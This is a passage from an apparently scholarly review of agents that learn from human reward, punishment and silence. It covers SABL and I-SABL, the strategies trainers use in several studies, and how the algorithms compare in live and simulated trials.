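I-SABL draws a new starting policy after every response, so its conclusions can change from one round to the next. This makes its behaviour less predictable but also leads it to try other actions. If one of them is correct, a reward-focused trainer will probably reward it, and the reward identifies it as correct. Running EM from several starting policies and keeping the best result is a standard remedy for local optima, but here it would favour the wrong answer until more evidence came in.

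The choice of prior matters more in this case. Loftin and colleagues make all combinations of μ+ and μ− equally probable because they know nothing about the trainer in advance, and they expect the prior to make little difference to the estimates given enough data. This uniform prior gives each of the four types of strategy, including the inactive one, a probability of exactly a quarter, yet punishment-focused trainers were rare among their volunteers. If the agent with three candidate strategies had initially given the punishment-focused one a tenth of the probability of each of the others, five silences after the mistaken reward would have left the probability of "right" at about 7%, and the agent would have moved on.

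Such a prior would make sense for a task like the rat chase, but a programmer can't safely use it for every task. In the language-command study by Peng and colleagues, punishment-focused training was more common than reward-focused training. With a uniform prior, the agent learns more slowly than it would from a good guess, but it avoids starting from a bad one.

### From single actions to goals

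So far the agent has learned a separate action for each situation. This becomes impractical when there are hundreds of situations, and it can miss what the trainer is trying to teach. Peng and colleagues give the example of a dog that learns to fetch a newspaper. The trainer wants the dog to bring her the paper wherever she is in the house, and doesn't want to teach it each step of every possible route.

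For tasks like this, *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* gives the agent a list of possible goals and a planning algorithm. In its 15 by 15 grid world, the trainer could have any of 48 destinations in mind. She might also want the agent to avoid neither, either one or both of two types of obstacle. That makes 48 × 4 = 192 possible tasks.

Each task has a numerical reward function: 1 for reaching the destination, −100 for entering a forbidden obstacle and 0 otherwise. Before training starts, the planner works out the best action in every square for each of the 192 functions. The planner uses these numbers only to turn a goal into a policy. The agent never receives them during training, and the trainer still communicates through reward, punishment and silence. Peng and colleagues define an action as correct if it is optimal for the trainer's true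 goal. When two routes are equally short, either first step is correct, so this version relaxes the assumption of a single right action.

With so few policies, the agent doesn't need EM. It keeps a probability for every combination of a task and one of three strategies: balanced, reward-focused or punishment-focused, with the same μ values and ε as in the worked example. The three exclude the inactive strategy because it was uncommon among the volunteers. With 192 tasks, there are 192 × 3 = 576 combinations. After each response, the agent updates all of their probabilities with Bayes' rule. The probability of a task is the sum of its three entries, and the probability of a strategy is the sum of its 192 entries.

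A single response now gives the agent information about every square on the grid. If the trainer rewards a step east, the agent lowers the probability of every goal for which east was a poor choice, and gives less weight to what those goals implied about other squares. It can therefore act correctly on squares where it has never received feedback. In simulations, this version learned almost as fast as SABL with the correct strategy.

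Knowing the list of possible goals can also help an agent infer the trainer's strategy. Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues illustrate this in *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions* with a T-shaped world of seven squares. The agent knows that the user wants it to reach one end of the crossbar, but it doesn't know which end, or which of the user's signals means "correct". If it only moves left and right along the crossbar, two readings fit the signals equally well: the goal is on the left and a certain signal means "correct", or the goal is on the right and the same signal means "incorrect". Moves up and down the stem reveal what the signals mean, because both goals require the agent to go up, but they don't help identify the goal. An agent that makes both kinds of move can work out what the signals mean and which end is the goal.

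The same reasoning applies to silence. If the trainer says nothing when the agent moves down the stem but responds when it moves up, she is probably reward-focused, whichever end she has in mind. Her silence after a move along the crossbar then suggests that the goal is at the other end. In most tasks, few moves are clearly right or wrong for every possible goal. Grizou and colleagues note that no single move has an unambiguous meaning in their grid world of 25 possible destinations, so their agent plans its moves to reduce its uncertainty about both the goal and the meaning of the signals. I-SABL estimates the strategy from whatever feedback or silence follows its actions, without planning them to reduce uncertainty.

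### Learning the meaning of commands

A list of goals also lets an agent connect feedback with language. In *Training an Agent to Ground Commands with Reward and Punishment*, MacGlashan, Littman and colleagues built an agent that learned the meaning of commands such as "take the blue chair to the yellow room" in a simulated home. The agent knew no English at first, but the designers gave it the types of task it might have to perform, such as going to a room or moving an object to one.

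Training starts with a command. A statistical translation model, originally developed for human languages, estimates how likely each possible task is given those words, and these estimates become the prior over goals. The agent plans a route for the most probable task and updates its beliefs after each step using the trainer's response. If another task becomes more probable, it switches to that one. When the session ends, the final probabilities become training data for the translation model, which should help the agent understand the next command better.

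One of the researchers trained the agent on seven commands, rewarding and punishing intermittently. The settings were μ+ = μ− = 0.7, so silence had no effect. The agent then carried out all five test commands correctly, including one to move a purple chair, which it had never seen.

In a second run, the trainer could only punish, and the researchers changed the settings to μ+ = 0.7 and μ− = 0.05. With ε = 0.1, each silence now multiplied the odds that an action was correct by about 5.5, so it counted as 0.78 of a reward. The agent misunderstood only the first and third commands. In the other five sessions the trainer gave no explicit feedback, so everything the agent learned from her in those sessions came from silence. It got four of the five test commands right immediately and corrected itself on the fifth after one punishment.

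This shows how much an agent can learn from silence, but it is only one run with a trainer who knew the system well. It also doesn't test whether an agent can infer a trainer's strategy, since the researchers entered the new values by hand. MacGlashan and colleagues mention in a footnote that I-SABL could learn them during training. An agent that did so would have had little evidence to learn from, because the trainer punished it in only two of the seven sessions. Treating silence as approval is also risky for any agent that follows its own best guess. If the trainer looks away while the agent carries out the wrong task, her silence will make it more confident in its mistake, and the translation model will then learn the wrong meaning for the command.

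Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016), in *A Need for Speed*, used the same language-learning system in a study with 60 paid online workers. They made the agent slow down when it was unsure of its next move, taking up to two seconds per step instead of half a second. The workers gave explicit feedback to a larger share of its actions when it moved slowly. The slowdown was meant to increase feedback, but it also means the agent's own behaviour changed how often the trainers stayed silent. A model with one constant pair of μ values can't represent this. It also can't follow a trainer who changes strategy partway through, which the researchers list as a limitation of the system. They also list as a limitation that the agent always pursues the most probable goal, so it can't take an exploratory action just to find out what the trainer means.

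## Which strategies trainers use

A learner that adapts to its trainer is useful only if trainers differ in when they stay silent. If almost everyone responded to almost every action, there would be little silence to interpret, and if almost everyone were reward-focused, a programmer could set SABL for that strategy instead of having it infer each trainer's. Loftin and colleagues counted strategies in two studies with volunteers and eight with paid online workers. Most volunteer sessions were reward-focused and most worker sessions were balanced. In a later study with a different task, trainers mostly stayed silent.

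### Classifying a session

All ten studies used the rat task. After a short tutorial on how to reward and punish, participants trained a series of agents, each starting from scratch. They pressed a button when they thought an agent had learned the task or would not improve further, and Loftin and colleagues kept only the sessions that ended this way.

For each session, μ+ is the share of correct actions that the trainer met with silence, and μ− is the same share for incorrect actions. The session is classified by whether each value is above or below one half. Suppose the dog makes 40 correct moves and 20 mistakes, and the trainer rewards 34 of the correct moves and punishes 5 of the mistakes. Then μ+ is 6/40 = 0.15 and μ− is 15/20 = 0.75, so the session counts as reward-focused. If she had punished 11 of the mistakes, μ− would have been 9/20 = 0.45 and the session would have counted as balanced.

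These shares differ somewhat from the μ values of the probability model because trainers sometimes misjudge an action. With an error rate of 0.085, a trainer whose true μ values are 0.1 and 0.9 will stay silent after about 17% of correct actions and 83% of incorrect ones. Errors move the two shares closer together, but they rarely move one across the dividing line unless it was already close.

### Volunteers

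The two volunteer studies produced 227 sessions. Of these, 125 (55%) were reward-focused, 93 (41%) balanced, 6 punishment-focused and 3 inactive. Some participants described their strategy as a deliberate choice. One wrote "I tried to Reward only", and another reported rewarding the dog for running to the right side and punishing it for running to the wrong one. Loftin and colleagues were reassured that so few sessions were inactive, since a trainer who hardly responds may be confused or not paying attention.

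These are counts of sessions, although the table in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* labels them as participants. The 227 sessions came from 105 people, about two each on average. (The 2015 paper also gives separate figures for the two studies, 71 and 26, which add up to only 97.) Someone who trained three dogs in the same way counts three times, so the percentages are less precise than they would be with 227 separate people.

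The majority for reward-focused strategies comes from the second study. In the first study, 71 of 144 sessions began with a balanced strategy and 64 with a reward-focused one. In the second, 62 of 83 sessions began with a reward-focused strategy and 19 with a balanced one.

Recruitment probably explains the difference. Loftin and colleagues looked for volunteers in a university game design class, on a computer science mailing list and in two online dog communities, one of them a Facebook group about training with positive reinforcement. The 2014 paper says that the second study recruited only from dog-training forums, while the 2015 paper says that both studies used the same sources in different proportions. Either way, people with dog-training experience were much more common in the second study, where only four participants had none.

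Participants rated their experience on a four-point scale from "None" to "I am an Expert". In the first study, more experienced participants were more likely to be reward-focused, and the relationship was statistically significant. The relationship looked weaker in the second study, but that study had only four inexperienced participants to compare with the others.

This fits the idea that people bring habits from training real dogs to training virtual ones. But experience may not be the only cause, because members of a group devoted to positive reinforcement have chosen that method as well as practised it. Dog owners who train with scolding might have behaved differently. The 55% is therefore a poor guide to how often the general public would train this way.

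### Paid workers

Loftin and colleagues ran the other eight studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Workers received $0.25, plus a bonus if the agent's policy became at least 90% correct. In the first three studies, the researchers varied what the agent and its target looked like. Workers trained a dog to chase rats, a robot to chase batteries, a snake to chase birds or an arrow to chase squares. The researchers expected people to punish a dog less readily than a snake or an object.

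| Agent's appearance | Balanced | Reward-focused | Punishment-focused | Inactive | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 151 (85%) | 25 (14%) | 1 | 1 | 178 |
| Robot | 188 (88%) | 21 (10%) | 0 | 4 | 213 |
| Snake | 64 (84%) | 7 (9%) | 2 | 3 | 76 |
| Arrow | 43 (83%) | 6 (12%) | 1 | 2 | 52 |

The reward-focused share fell from 55% in the volunteer studies to 14%, although the task and the dog were the same. It probably fell largely because dog trainers were no longer overrepresented. The bonus may also have contributed, since *Learning Something from Nothing* warns that it may have biased workers' strategies, and a worker who wants the agent to reach 90% has a reason to tell it as much as possible.

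The way the researchers selected sessions also favours balanced trainers. To exclude workers who did the bare minimum for their pay, they counted only sessions in which the agent's policy became at least 50% correct. An agent that guesses among four directions starts at about 25%, and a trainer who rarely responds will seldom get it to 50%. Reward-focused workers were also at a disadvantage, because the program randomly assigned each agent either I-SABL or a balanced version of SABL that ignores silence. The true shares of inactive and reward-focused workers may therefore be higher than the table shows. The number of people represented in the table is also unclear, because the 2014 paper reports 211 participants for these three studies and the 2015 paper reports 444, even though the session counts are identical.

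Workers in the first Mechanical Turk study made fewer mistakes in their feedback than volunteers, with estimated error rates of 0.034 and 0.085. The bonus may have made workers more careful. If the researchers applied the 50% rule here too, it would also have removed some of the least accurate trainers. The two figures are hard to compare, however, because estimates from explicit feedback miss many of a reward-focused trainer's errors, and the volunteers included more of these trainers.

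### Does the agent's appearance matter?

The differences between the four images are small. Loftin and colleagues found no significant difference between the dog and the robot (p > 0.21) or between the snake and the arrow (p = 0.10). The snake and arrow counts are so alike that the second p-value should be close to 1, but the difference is not significant with either value.

They still see weak evidence for an effect. Among workers without dog-training experience, a higher percentage seemed to be reward-focused with the dog than with the robot. They suggest that empathy made these workers reluctant to punish the dog. This is a reasonable guess, but the groups are small because the 46 reward-focused sessions are divided by both experience and image.

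*Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025), a pilot study, tested the same idea with a physical robot. Fourteen people watched recordings of a robot arm picking up a soft toy and pressed one key for positive feedback and another for negative. The robot's screen showed either a "cute" face, with large eyes set low, or a plainer one. Participants gave 2.65 positive responses per negative one to the cute robot and 1.71 to the other, but with so few people the difference was not significant (p = 0.061, one-sided test).

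Even a clear result would not have shown how appearance affects silence. The ratio of positive to negative responses can rise because people praise more, let more mistakes pass in silence, or praise failures. μ− would go up only if people let more mistakes pass.

### Showing progress, adding a cry and raising the bonus

The other five Mechanical Turk studies used the dog. In two, the screen showed what percentage of the dog's policy was currently correct. In another two, the dog gave an audible cry when the worker punished it. Three of the five also raised the bonus from $0.25 to $0.75. The first row of the table repeats the earlier dog sessions for comparison.

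| Condition | Bonus | Balanced | Reward-focused | Other | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dog | $0.25 | 151 (85%) | 25 (14%) | 2 | 178 |
| Accuracy shown | $0.25 | 32 (84%) | 3 (8%) | 3 | 38 |
| Cry when punished | $0.25 | 18 (72%) | 6 (24%) | 1 | 25 |
| Plain dog | $0.75 | 46 (88%) | 5 (10%) | 1 | 52 |
| Accuracy shown | $0.75 | 38 (79%) | 7 (15%) | 3 | 48 |
| Cry when punished | $0.75 | 33 (72%) | 11 (24%) | 2 | 46 |

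Tripling the bonus made little difference to how workers trained the plain dog. Every worker could earn a bonus, though, so having one at all may still have had an effect.

Loftin and colleagues found no significant differences among the three conditions with the $0.75 bonus (p = 0.35), or between the accuracy display and the cry with the $0.25 bonus (p = 0.25). They still conclude that both the display and the cry made workers more likely to be reward-focused. The counts don't support this for the display, because its share of reward-focused workers was higher than the plain dog's with the $0.75 bonus but lower with the $0.25 bonus.

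The evidence that the cry had an effect is stronger. Both times, 24% of the sessions with the cry were reward-focused. The combined figures are 17 of 71 sessions (24%) with the cry and 30 of 230 (13%) with the plain dog. If every session were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in thirty. But some workers contributed more than one session (30 workers supplied the 46 sessions with the cry and the higher bonus), and it is easy to find one such gap by searching a table for the most striking comparison. Still, a larger test is worthwhile, because the researchers had predicted this effect and couldn't check whether some workers had weakened it by leaving their speakers off.

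### Changes during a session

To check whether trainers changed strategy during a session, Loftin and colleagues split each volunteer session in half by time and classified the halves separately. Both halves had the same strategy in 122 of 144 sessions (84.7%) in the first study and 76 of 83 (92%) in the second.

The most common change was from reward-focused to balanced, which happened in 10 sessions of the first study. *Learning Something from Nothing* (2014) reports this as 15.6%, which is 10 of the 64 sessions that began reward-focused, while the 2015 paper reports it as 6.9%, which is 10 of all 144 sessions. The 2014 paper prints the 15.6% beside the 84.7% of sessions with no change, as if both were shares of the same total, but they add up to more than 100%.

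Loftin and colleagues suggest that these trainers began to punish once the dog had mostly learned the task, to protect what it had learned. The 2014 paper adds that the change often coincided with better performance by the dog. However, a dog that performs well makes few mistakes, so the estimate of μ− in the second half depends on only a few responses. Suppose a trainer punishes each mistake with probability 0.4 throughout, which makes her reward-focused. If the dog makes only three mistakes in the second half, there is a 35% chance that she punishes at least two of them and appears to have become balanced.

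Chance of this kind should also produce changes in the other direction, and there were four. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 would occur about 18% of the time. The second study had two changes each way. So the shift towards punishment is plausible but unproven.

The 84.7% is also a generous measure of consistency, because trainers can change how they give feedback and still count as keeping the same strategy. For example, a trainer who ignores mistakes throughout but rewards 95% of correct actions at first and 55% later is reward-focused in both halves, even though the meaning of her silence has changed a good deal.

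### When the dog follows commands

In the 2015 language-command study by Peng and colleagues, most trainers rarely responded. Thirty Mechanical Turk workers trained a virtual dog to carry out three commands in a simulated home, such as "move the blue chair to the purple room", and then trained a new dog on the same three. The dog took small or large steps, at short or long intervals. The researchers again used one half as the dividing line. Workers could train the same command more than once, so there were more cases than the 180 assigned tasks.

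| Command | Balanced | Reward-focused | Punishment-focused | Inactive | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to the yellow room | 1 | 0 | 27 | 57 | 85 |
| Move the blue chair to the purple room | 2 | 7 | 7 | 104 | 120 |
| Move the red bag to the blue room | 2 | 4 | 8 | 88 | 102 |
| Total | 5 | 11 | 42 | 249 | 307 |

Of these cases, 81% were inactive and 14% were punishment-focused, while the two strategies that dominated the rat task together made up only 5%. Peng and colleagues also break the results down by step size and speed in a second table, which adds up to 352 cases instead of 307, with 290 inactive and 46 punishment-focused. They don't explain the difference, but the proportions are almost the same, so either table supports the same conclusion.

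Yet the workers taught the dog the right behaviour in 90% of the tasks, and 20 of the 30 succeeded in all six of theirs. This was possible because the dog planned routes to a goal and often walked correctly without any feedback.

Peng and colleagues think this frequent success led workers to ignore good behaviour and step in only when something went wrong. The results for the first and easiest command fit their explanation. It didn't require moving any objects, the dog made few mistakes, and 32% of cases were punishment-focused, compared with 6% and 8% for the other two commands.

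Two features of the study may have added to the contrast with the rat task. Workers learned from the tutorial that the dog could take punishment as a sign to consider a different task, which gave them a specific reason to punish. The classification also counts each step separately. If the dog takes ten correct steps and the worker rewards it twice, eight steps count as silence, even if she feels that she has praised the whole walk. In the rat task, rats came one at a time and workers judged each one separately. The "inactive" label in this study may therefore reflect the size of the steps as much as the trainers' habits.

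Training was also punishment-focused in 20% of cases with long intervals between the dog's steps, compared with 9% with short ones. Peng and colleagues suggest that workers lost patience with a slow dog. But the number of punishment-focused cases was the same whether the dog took small steps quickly or slowly, and workers trained the slow dogs 37% less often.

### Less feedback after success

Strategies changed more often in this study than in the rat task. Twenty-six of the 30 workers changed strategy at least once, within a task or between tasks. Workers trained 54 of the 180 tasks more than once, and in 38 of these (70%) they gave less explicit feedback over time. In the repeated tasks, 71% of strategy changes were from reward-focused or punishment-focused to inactive.

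Peng and colleagues link the decline in feedback to the dog's success. In 90% of the cases where a worker went from punishment-focused to inactive, the dog had already learned the command, and the researchers think the worker was now testing it rather than teaching it. In 84% of the cases where feedback fell from one session to the next, the dog had reached its goal in the earlier session. These percentages don't establish the link, because the dog learned 90% of its tasks in the study, so most changes of any kind would follow a success. A better test would compare how often feedback fell after successes and after failures.

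*On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024) makes the link more credible. It reports that people spend more time teaching a robot and give it more detailed feedback when it makes errors. If trainers give more feedback after mistakes, a well-trained agent will receive less feedback, and some of its trainer's silence will result from its success. In the rat task, the suggested change was towards more punishment after mistakes, while here it was towards no response to anything. An agent that expects all trainers to change in the same way as its performance improves would be wrong about one group or the other.

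### Trainers also differ in what they reward

The trainers described so far differed only in when they responded. *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which trainers had to respond every time. Thirty-six people watched a robot play Set, a game in which the player looks for three cards that follow certain rules about number, shape, colour and fill, and scored each attempt from 1 to 10. Everyone saw the same attempts, and the robot did not learn during the session.

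Participants agreed about successful attempts, which they gave an average of 9.87, but they differed on which failed attempts earned partial credit. Nine participants gave it only for including some of the right cards, seven only for satisfying some of the game's rules, and twenty for both.

Georgiou and colleagues then fitted a simple formula to each person's scores, used it to score ten million simulated attempts, and trained a separate neural network on each set. The networks used smaller boards of eight cards, where a random choice of three is right about 2% of the time. After training, the best network solved every test board and the worst solved only 3.2%. The formulas smoothed out each person's inconsistencies, so the gap came from different ideas of what counts as "nearly right" rather than from careless scoring. The participants' familiarity with machine learning, AI or the game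 made no significant difference to how well their networks did.

If a trainer stays silent after some mistakes and punishes others, SABL treats the variation as random. The Set experiment suggests that she may instead be staying silent after near misses and punishing worse mistakes. The experiment can't test this, because its trainers weren't allowed to stay silent.

*CHARM* (Fang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a trainer's background can predict her feedback. In the study, 46 people recruited in a university building watched a simulated robot assemble parts and make coffee. The robot paused every 30 actions for a rating on a five-point scale. The accuracy of the ratings correlated only weakly with participants' experience of robots (0.25) and relevant education (0.16).

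Predictions improved much more when a model received all the answers to a questionnaire on experience, education, personality and teaching style. Its accuracy rose from 32.6% to 55.8% on the five-point scale, and from 79.4% to 87.0% when it only had to tell positive ratings from negative ones. However, Fang and colleagues chose the test ratings at random, so the same people appeared in both the training data and the test data. A full set of answers can identify a person almost uniquely, so the model may have learned how each individual tends to rate. The result is good evidence that people have stable habits, but it doesn't show that a questionnaire could reveal the habits of someone new. A programmer would need that information to set SABL's parameters before training.

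Prompting people for feedback hides some of these habits, as Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) found in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In their virtual-reality workshop, people sorted crates beside a robot and gave a thumbs up or down on whether it kept enough distance from others. One group answered regular prompts, and the other responded whenever they liked. The prompted group gave 9.22 responses on average (SD 0.76) and the unprompted group gave 5.24 (SD 2.4), so the number of responses varied about three times as much among people who weren't prompted.

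People who chose when to give feedback also gave a smaller share of positive responses (78%, against 93% for those who were prompted), and their feedback better reflected how safe they felt with the robot. The difference in positivity may be partly due to the prompts appearing just as the robot completed a delivery. Coroiu and colleagues excluded four of their 48 participants because they gave no feedback at all. That is reasonable in a study of feedback, but like the 50% rule on Mechanical Turk, it leaves out the most silent trainers.

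### What the one-half rule hides

Sorting trainers into four categories makes them easy to count, but it doesn't show the ratio of μ+ to μ−, which determines how much an agent could learn from silence. The table shows four hypothetical trainers, each with an error rate of 0.05.

| μ+ | μ− | Category | Silence multiplies the odds of "correct" by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | Reward-focused | 0.16 |
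| 0.45 | 0.55 | Reward-focused | 0.83 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | Balanced | 3.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | Inactive | 1.51 |

The rule groups the second trainer with the first, but her silence means almost nothing. The third is balanced, and an agent could learn far more from her silence than from the second trainer's. In the first three Mechanical Turk studies by Loftin and colleagues, 446 of the 519 sessions were balanced. The published counts don't show how many of those leaned one way, like the third trainer's, which matters a great deal when so many sessions are balanced.

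The fourth trainer matters most for the command-following dog. If workers mostly ignored good steps and corrected some of the bad ones, as Peng and colleagues believe, then many of the 249 inactive cases may have looked like hers. One silence from her is weak evidence, about a seventh as strong as a reward, but silences add up over a long walk. If she decided afresh at every step, ten silent steps would favour the goal the dog was heading for by about 60 to 1 over a goal for which all ten were wrong. If she was judging the walk as a whole, or had stopped watching, the same ten silences would be much weaker evidence.

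## Learning speed with human trainers

Loftin and colleagues used the two volunteer studies both to count strategies and to test their algorithms. Each new dog ran one of the algorithms under test, in random order. The first study compared SABL with two learners that treat feedback as numbers, and the second compared SABL with I-SABL. In both studies, SABL used the balanced setting (μ+ = μ− = 0.1), so it ignored silence.

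### The two numeric baselines

The numeric learners, M−0 and M+0, count a reward as +1 and a punishment as −1, and take the action with the highest average. Untried actions have a value of zero. M−0 skips silent rounds, as TAMER does, while M+0 counts them as zeros, as COBOT did.

Suppose the dog has learned to run left when a rat comes from a certain point. The trainer rewards this four times, then stops responding because they are satisfied. Much later, they hit the punishment key by accident.

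| Responses to "left" so far | M−0 average | M+0 average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 rewards | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| then 6 silences | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| then 10 more silences | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| then 1 mistaken punishment | 0.60 | 0.14 |

In M+0, silence lowers the average even though the dog is still doing the right thing. Loftin and colleagues write that the estimate returns to zero after enough silent rounds, but a plain average only approaches zero, so "left" stays above the untried actions and the dog keeps choosing it. The decline is more dangerous in a learner that gives recent rounds extra weight, as many reinforcement learners do. If each response moved the estimate a fifth of the way towards the new value, sixteen silences would take it from 1 to 0.03. The accidental punishment would then take it to −0.18, and the dog would try something else.

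Peng and colleagues point out that silence can also raise an action's average. In M+0, if an action has been punished once, one silence raises its average from −1 to −0.5. This affects the dog's choice only when all the alternatives also have negative averages. M−0 and M+0 should therefore behave alike in most situations if the trainer sends one signal at a time.

Both baselines are much simpler than the systems they imitate. TAMER can generalise across situations, and Knox and Stone extended it to spread the credit for a late signal over several recent actions. COBOT learned a separate policy for each user. The study therefore compares ways of interpreting feedback, and SABL's better results than M−0 don't show that it would outperform TAMER.

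### SABL against the baselines

The first study had 126 participants, of whom 71 completed at least one session. SABL reached a fully correct policy, with the right direction for all twelve arrival points, in 53% of its sessions, compared with 17% for M−0 and 19% for M+0. Both differences from SABL were significant (p < 0.01, chi-squared tests). If the study's 144 sessions were split evenly among the three algorithms, these percentages represent about 25, 8 and 9 sessions.

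Loftin and colleagues measured speed by counting the rounds until the policy was 50%, 75% and 100% correct, and until the trainer ended the session. SABL needed fewer rounds on average for every measure except 50% correct (p < 0.05, unpaired t-tests), where the difference was not significant. All the averages were below 120 rounds, or four minutes of training.

The average number of rounds to reach 100% correctness includes only the sessions that reached it, which were fewer than one in five for the baselines. Those sessions probably went best, so the averages likely understate SABL's lead. Loftin and colleagues also conclude that people can train their algorithms with less feedback, but in their live results they report the number of rounds, not the number of rewards and punishments. Fewer rounds usually mean less feedback, but not always.

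SABL and M−0 both ignored silent rounds in the first study, so SABL's lead came from its other two features, not from interpreting silence. SABL treats each signal as evidence about which action is correct, and it counts only the last signal in a round.

With equal μ values, SABL always picks the action with the highest number of rewards minus punishments, whatever error rate below one half the programmer has assumed. M−0 makes the same choices if the trainer sends one signal per round and never makes a mistake, but its choices diverge from SABL's after errors.

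Suppose the trainer accidentally punishes the right direction the first time the dog tries it, then correctly punishes the other three. All four directions are now tied in both learners. In SABL, a second punishment for a wrong direction ranks it below the rest, so the dog tries another and returns to the right direction after at most three more mistakes. In M−0, a wrong direction's average is −1 after one punishment and still −1 after ten, so it stays tied with the others. If the program breaks ties at random, the dog will eventually find the right direction. If it always picks the first tied direction on its list, the dog may repeat the same mistake for the rest of the session. If this happens at even one of the twelve arrival points, the policy cannot be fully correct.

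The other difference is that M−0 and M+0 add up all the signals a trainer sends in one round, while SABL uses only the last. If a trainer accidentally rewards a mistake and immediately corrects herself with a punishment, M−0 and M+0 record zero, while SABL records the punishment. Five quick rewards for a wrong move would take five single punishments to cancel in M−0, but only one in SABL. Loftin and colleagues chose the last-signal rule partly to make early mistakes easier to overcome.

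The study can't show how much each feature contributed, because no version of M−0 used the last-signal rule. It also doesn't show that a learner has to be Bayesian to do this well. A learner that counted the last signal of each round as +1 or −1 and kept a running total instead of an average would have ranked the actions exactly as SABL did. The result is therefore good evidence against these two baselines but much weaker evidence against treating feedback as numbers in general.

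M−0 and M+0 finished within two percentage points of each other, so it made little difference here whether the algorithm skipped silence or scored it as zero, as expected from the arithmetic. Loftin and colleagues considered giving M+0 a positive or negative value for silence to match the trainer's strategy, but they didn't test this and knew of no earlier work that had.

### I-SABL against SABL

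The second study compared I-SABL, which used the trainer's silence, with SABL, which did not. Of its 43 participants, 26 completed at least one session. I-SABL reached a fully correct policy in 50% of its sessions and SABL in 23% (p < 0.01). Both took almost the same number of rounds to get the policy 50% and 75% correct. I-SABL took significantly fewer rounds only to reach a fully correct policy (p = 0.01) and to reach the point where the trainer ended the session (p < 0.05).

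Loftin and colleagues expected the gap between I-SABL and SABL to appear late, because I-SABL has no advantage until it has enough explicit feedback to infer the trainer's strategy. From then on, it can also learn from silences, including those from the first minute of training.

A late gap would also appear without any inference. If a trainer rewards every correct move and is silent after every mistake, a learner that knows this from the start never repeats a wrong direction, so it finds the right one within four visits to an arrival point. A learner that ignores silence and breaks ties at random may keep trying the same wrong direction. The table shows the average share of arrival points for which each learner would have found the right direction.

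| Visits to each arrival point | Ignores silence | Reads silence as a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 44% | 50% |
| 3 | 58% | 75% |
| 4 | 68% | 100% |
| 10 | 94% | 100% |

The gap between the learners is small at the halfway mark but large by the end. If every point comes up equally often, the learner that interprets silence has learned all twelve directions after at most 48 rounds. The other has only an even chance of having learned all twelve after 120 rounds, because it is often still missing one or two.

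The results at 75% are therefore more informative than those at 100%. A learner that understood silence from the start should reach 75% almost two visits per arrival point sooner than one that ignored it, but I-SABL was hardly any faster. This fits with I-SABL having spent the early rounds working out the trainer's strategy. But with so few sessions, the study could also have missed a real difference of this size.

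SABL did much worse in the second study than in the first, with 23% of sessions fully correct instead of 53%, and it needed more rounds on average. Loftin and colleagues attribute this to the larger share of reward-focused dog trainers, who gave SABL less explicit feedback. The participants may also have differed in other ways, such as patience or skill with the keys, but the drop is what one would expect if ignoring silence hurts learning with reward-focused trainers.

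The drop also means that I-SABL's 50% can't be compared with M−0's 17% in the first study. SABL's results show that the second group's feedback was harder to learn from, and the second study had no numeric baseline. Loftin and colleagues argue that M−0 and M+0 would probably have done worse with this group too, as SABL did, since neither accounts for the trainer's strategy, but they accept that they can't compare I-SABL with the numeric learners directly.

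A more serious omission is SABL with a reward-focused setting, which would have suited most of the second study's trainers from the first round without spending time on inference. It might have matched or beaten I-SABL. The study therefore supports using silence, but it doesn't show that inferring each trainer's strategy works better than assuming one well-chosen strategy for all of them. Loftin and colleagues made that comparison only with simulated trainers.

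### Who finished, and when they stopped

The second study's result depends on very few people. According to the technical report version of *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, 51 of the 71 people in the first study and 18 of the 26 in the second completed at least two sessions. The other eight people in the second study completed one session each, so the 18 supplied about 75 of its 83 sessions, an average of more than four each. With only two algorithms to try, many of them must have trained the same one more than once.

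The significance tests treat all these sessions as independent. If a few skilled and persistent trainers happened to get I-SABL more often than SABL, part of the gap is due to them. Comparing each trainer's I-SABL sessions with their own SABL sessions would have dealt with this. The problem is smaller in the first study because it had more people, fewer sessions per person and a larger gap.

Because participants decided when to stop, a short session can mean that the agent learned quickly or that the trainer gave up early. For SABL in the first study and I-SABL in the second, quick learning is the better explanation, because they also reached full correctness more often. But the percentages depend on the trainers' standards as well as the agents' learning, since a trainer who was happy with eleven correct directions out of twelve and stopped there counted against the algorithm.

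The analysis excluded people who never ended a session, who made up 55 of 126 participants in the first study and 17 of 43 in the second. If people tended to quit when the dog wasn't learning, the missing sessions include some of the weaker algorithms' worst, and the true gaps between algorithms are larger than the published ones. Loftin and colleagues don't report which algorithms these people were training when they left.

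The dog's performance may also change the feedback it gets. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* reports an experiment in which each of three groups watched a virtual dog behave badly, passably or well for two episodes, then gave feedback on a final episode. For the same first step, people who had seen the bad dog tended to give positive feedback, and the others tended to give negative feedback. The rat task leaves less room for this effect, since each move either chases the rat away or doesn't, but a trainer may still respond differently to a dog that has been failing for two minutes. Live trials can't hold the feedback constant while changing the algorithm, so it is harder to tell how much of an algorithm's lead comes from better inference and how much from the different feedback a faster learner receives. This hardly matters to a programmer choosing between algorithms,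 because real users will react to the agent too.

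## Simulated trainers: speed-ups and failures

In the live trials, the researchers could only estimate each trainer's strategy, and an agent that learned faster also changed the feedback it got. Simulation avoids both problems because a simulated trainer is a short program that rewards, punishes or stays silent with probabilities the researcher sets. The researcher can therefore change the strategy without changing anything else. Loftin and colleagues ran simulated trainers in bandit tasks and in the grid world. In the grid world they also compared I-SABL with SABL given the right strategy, which they had not done in their second volunteer study.

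### Bandit tasks

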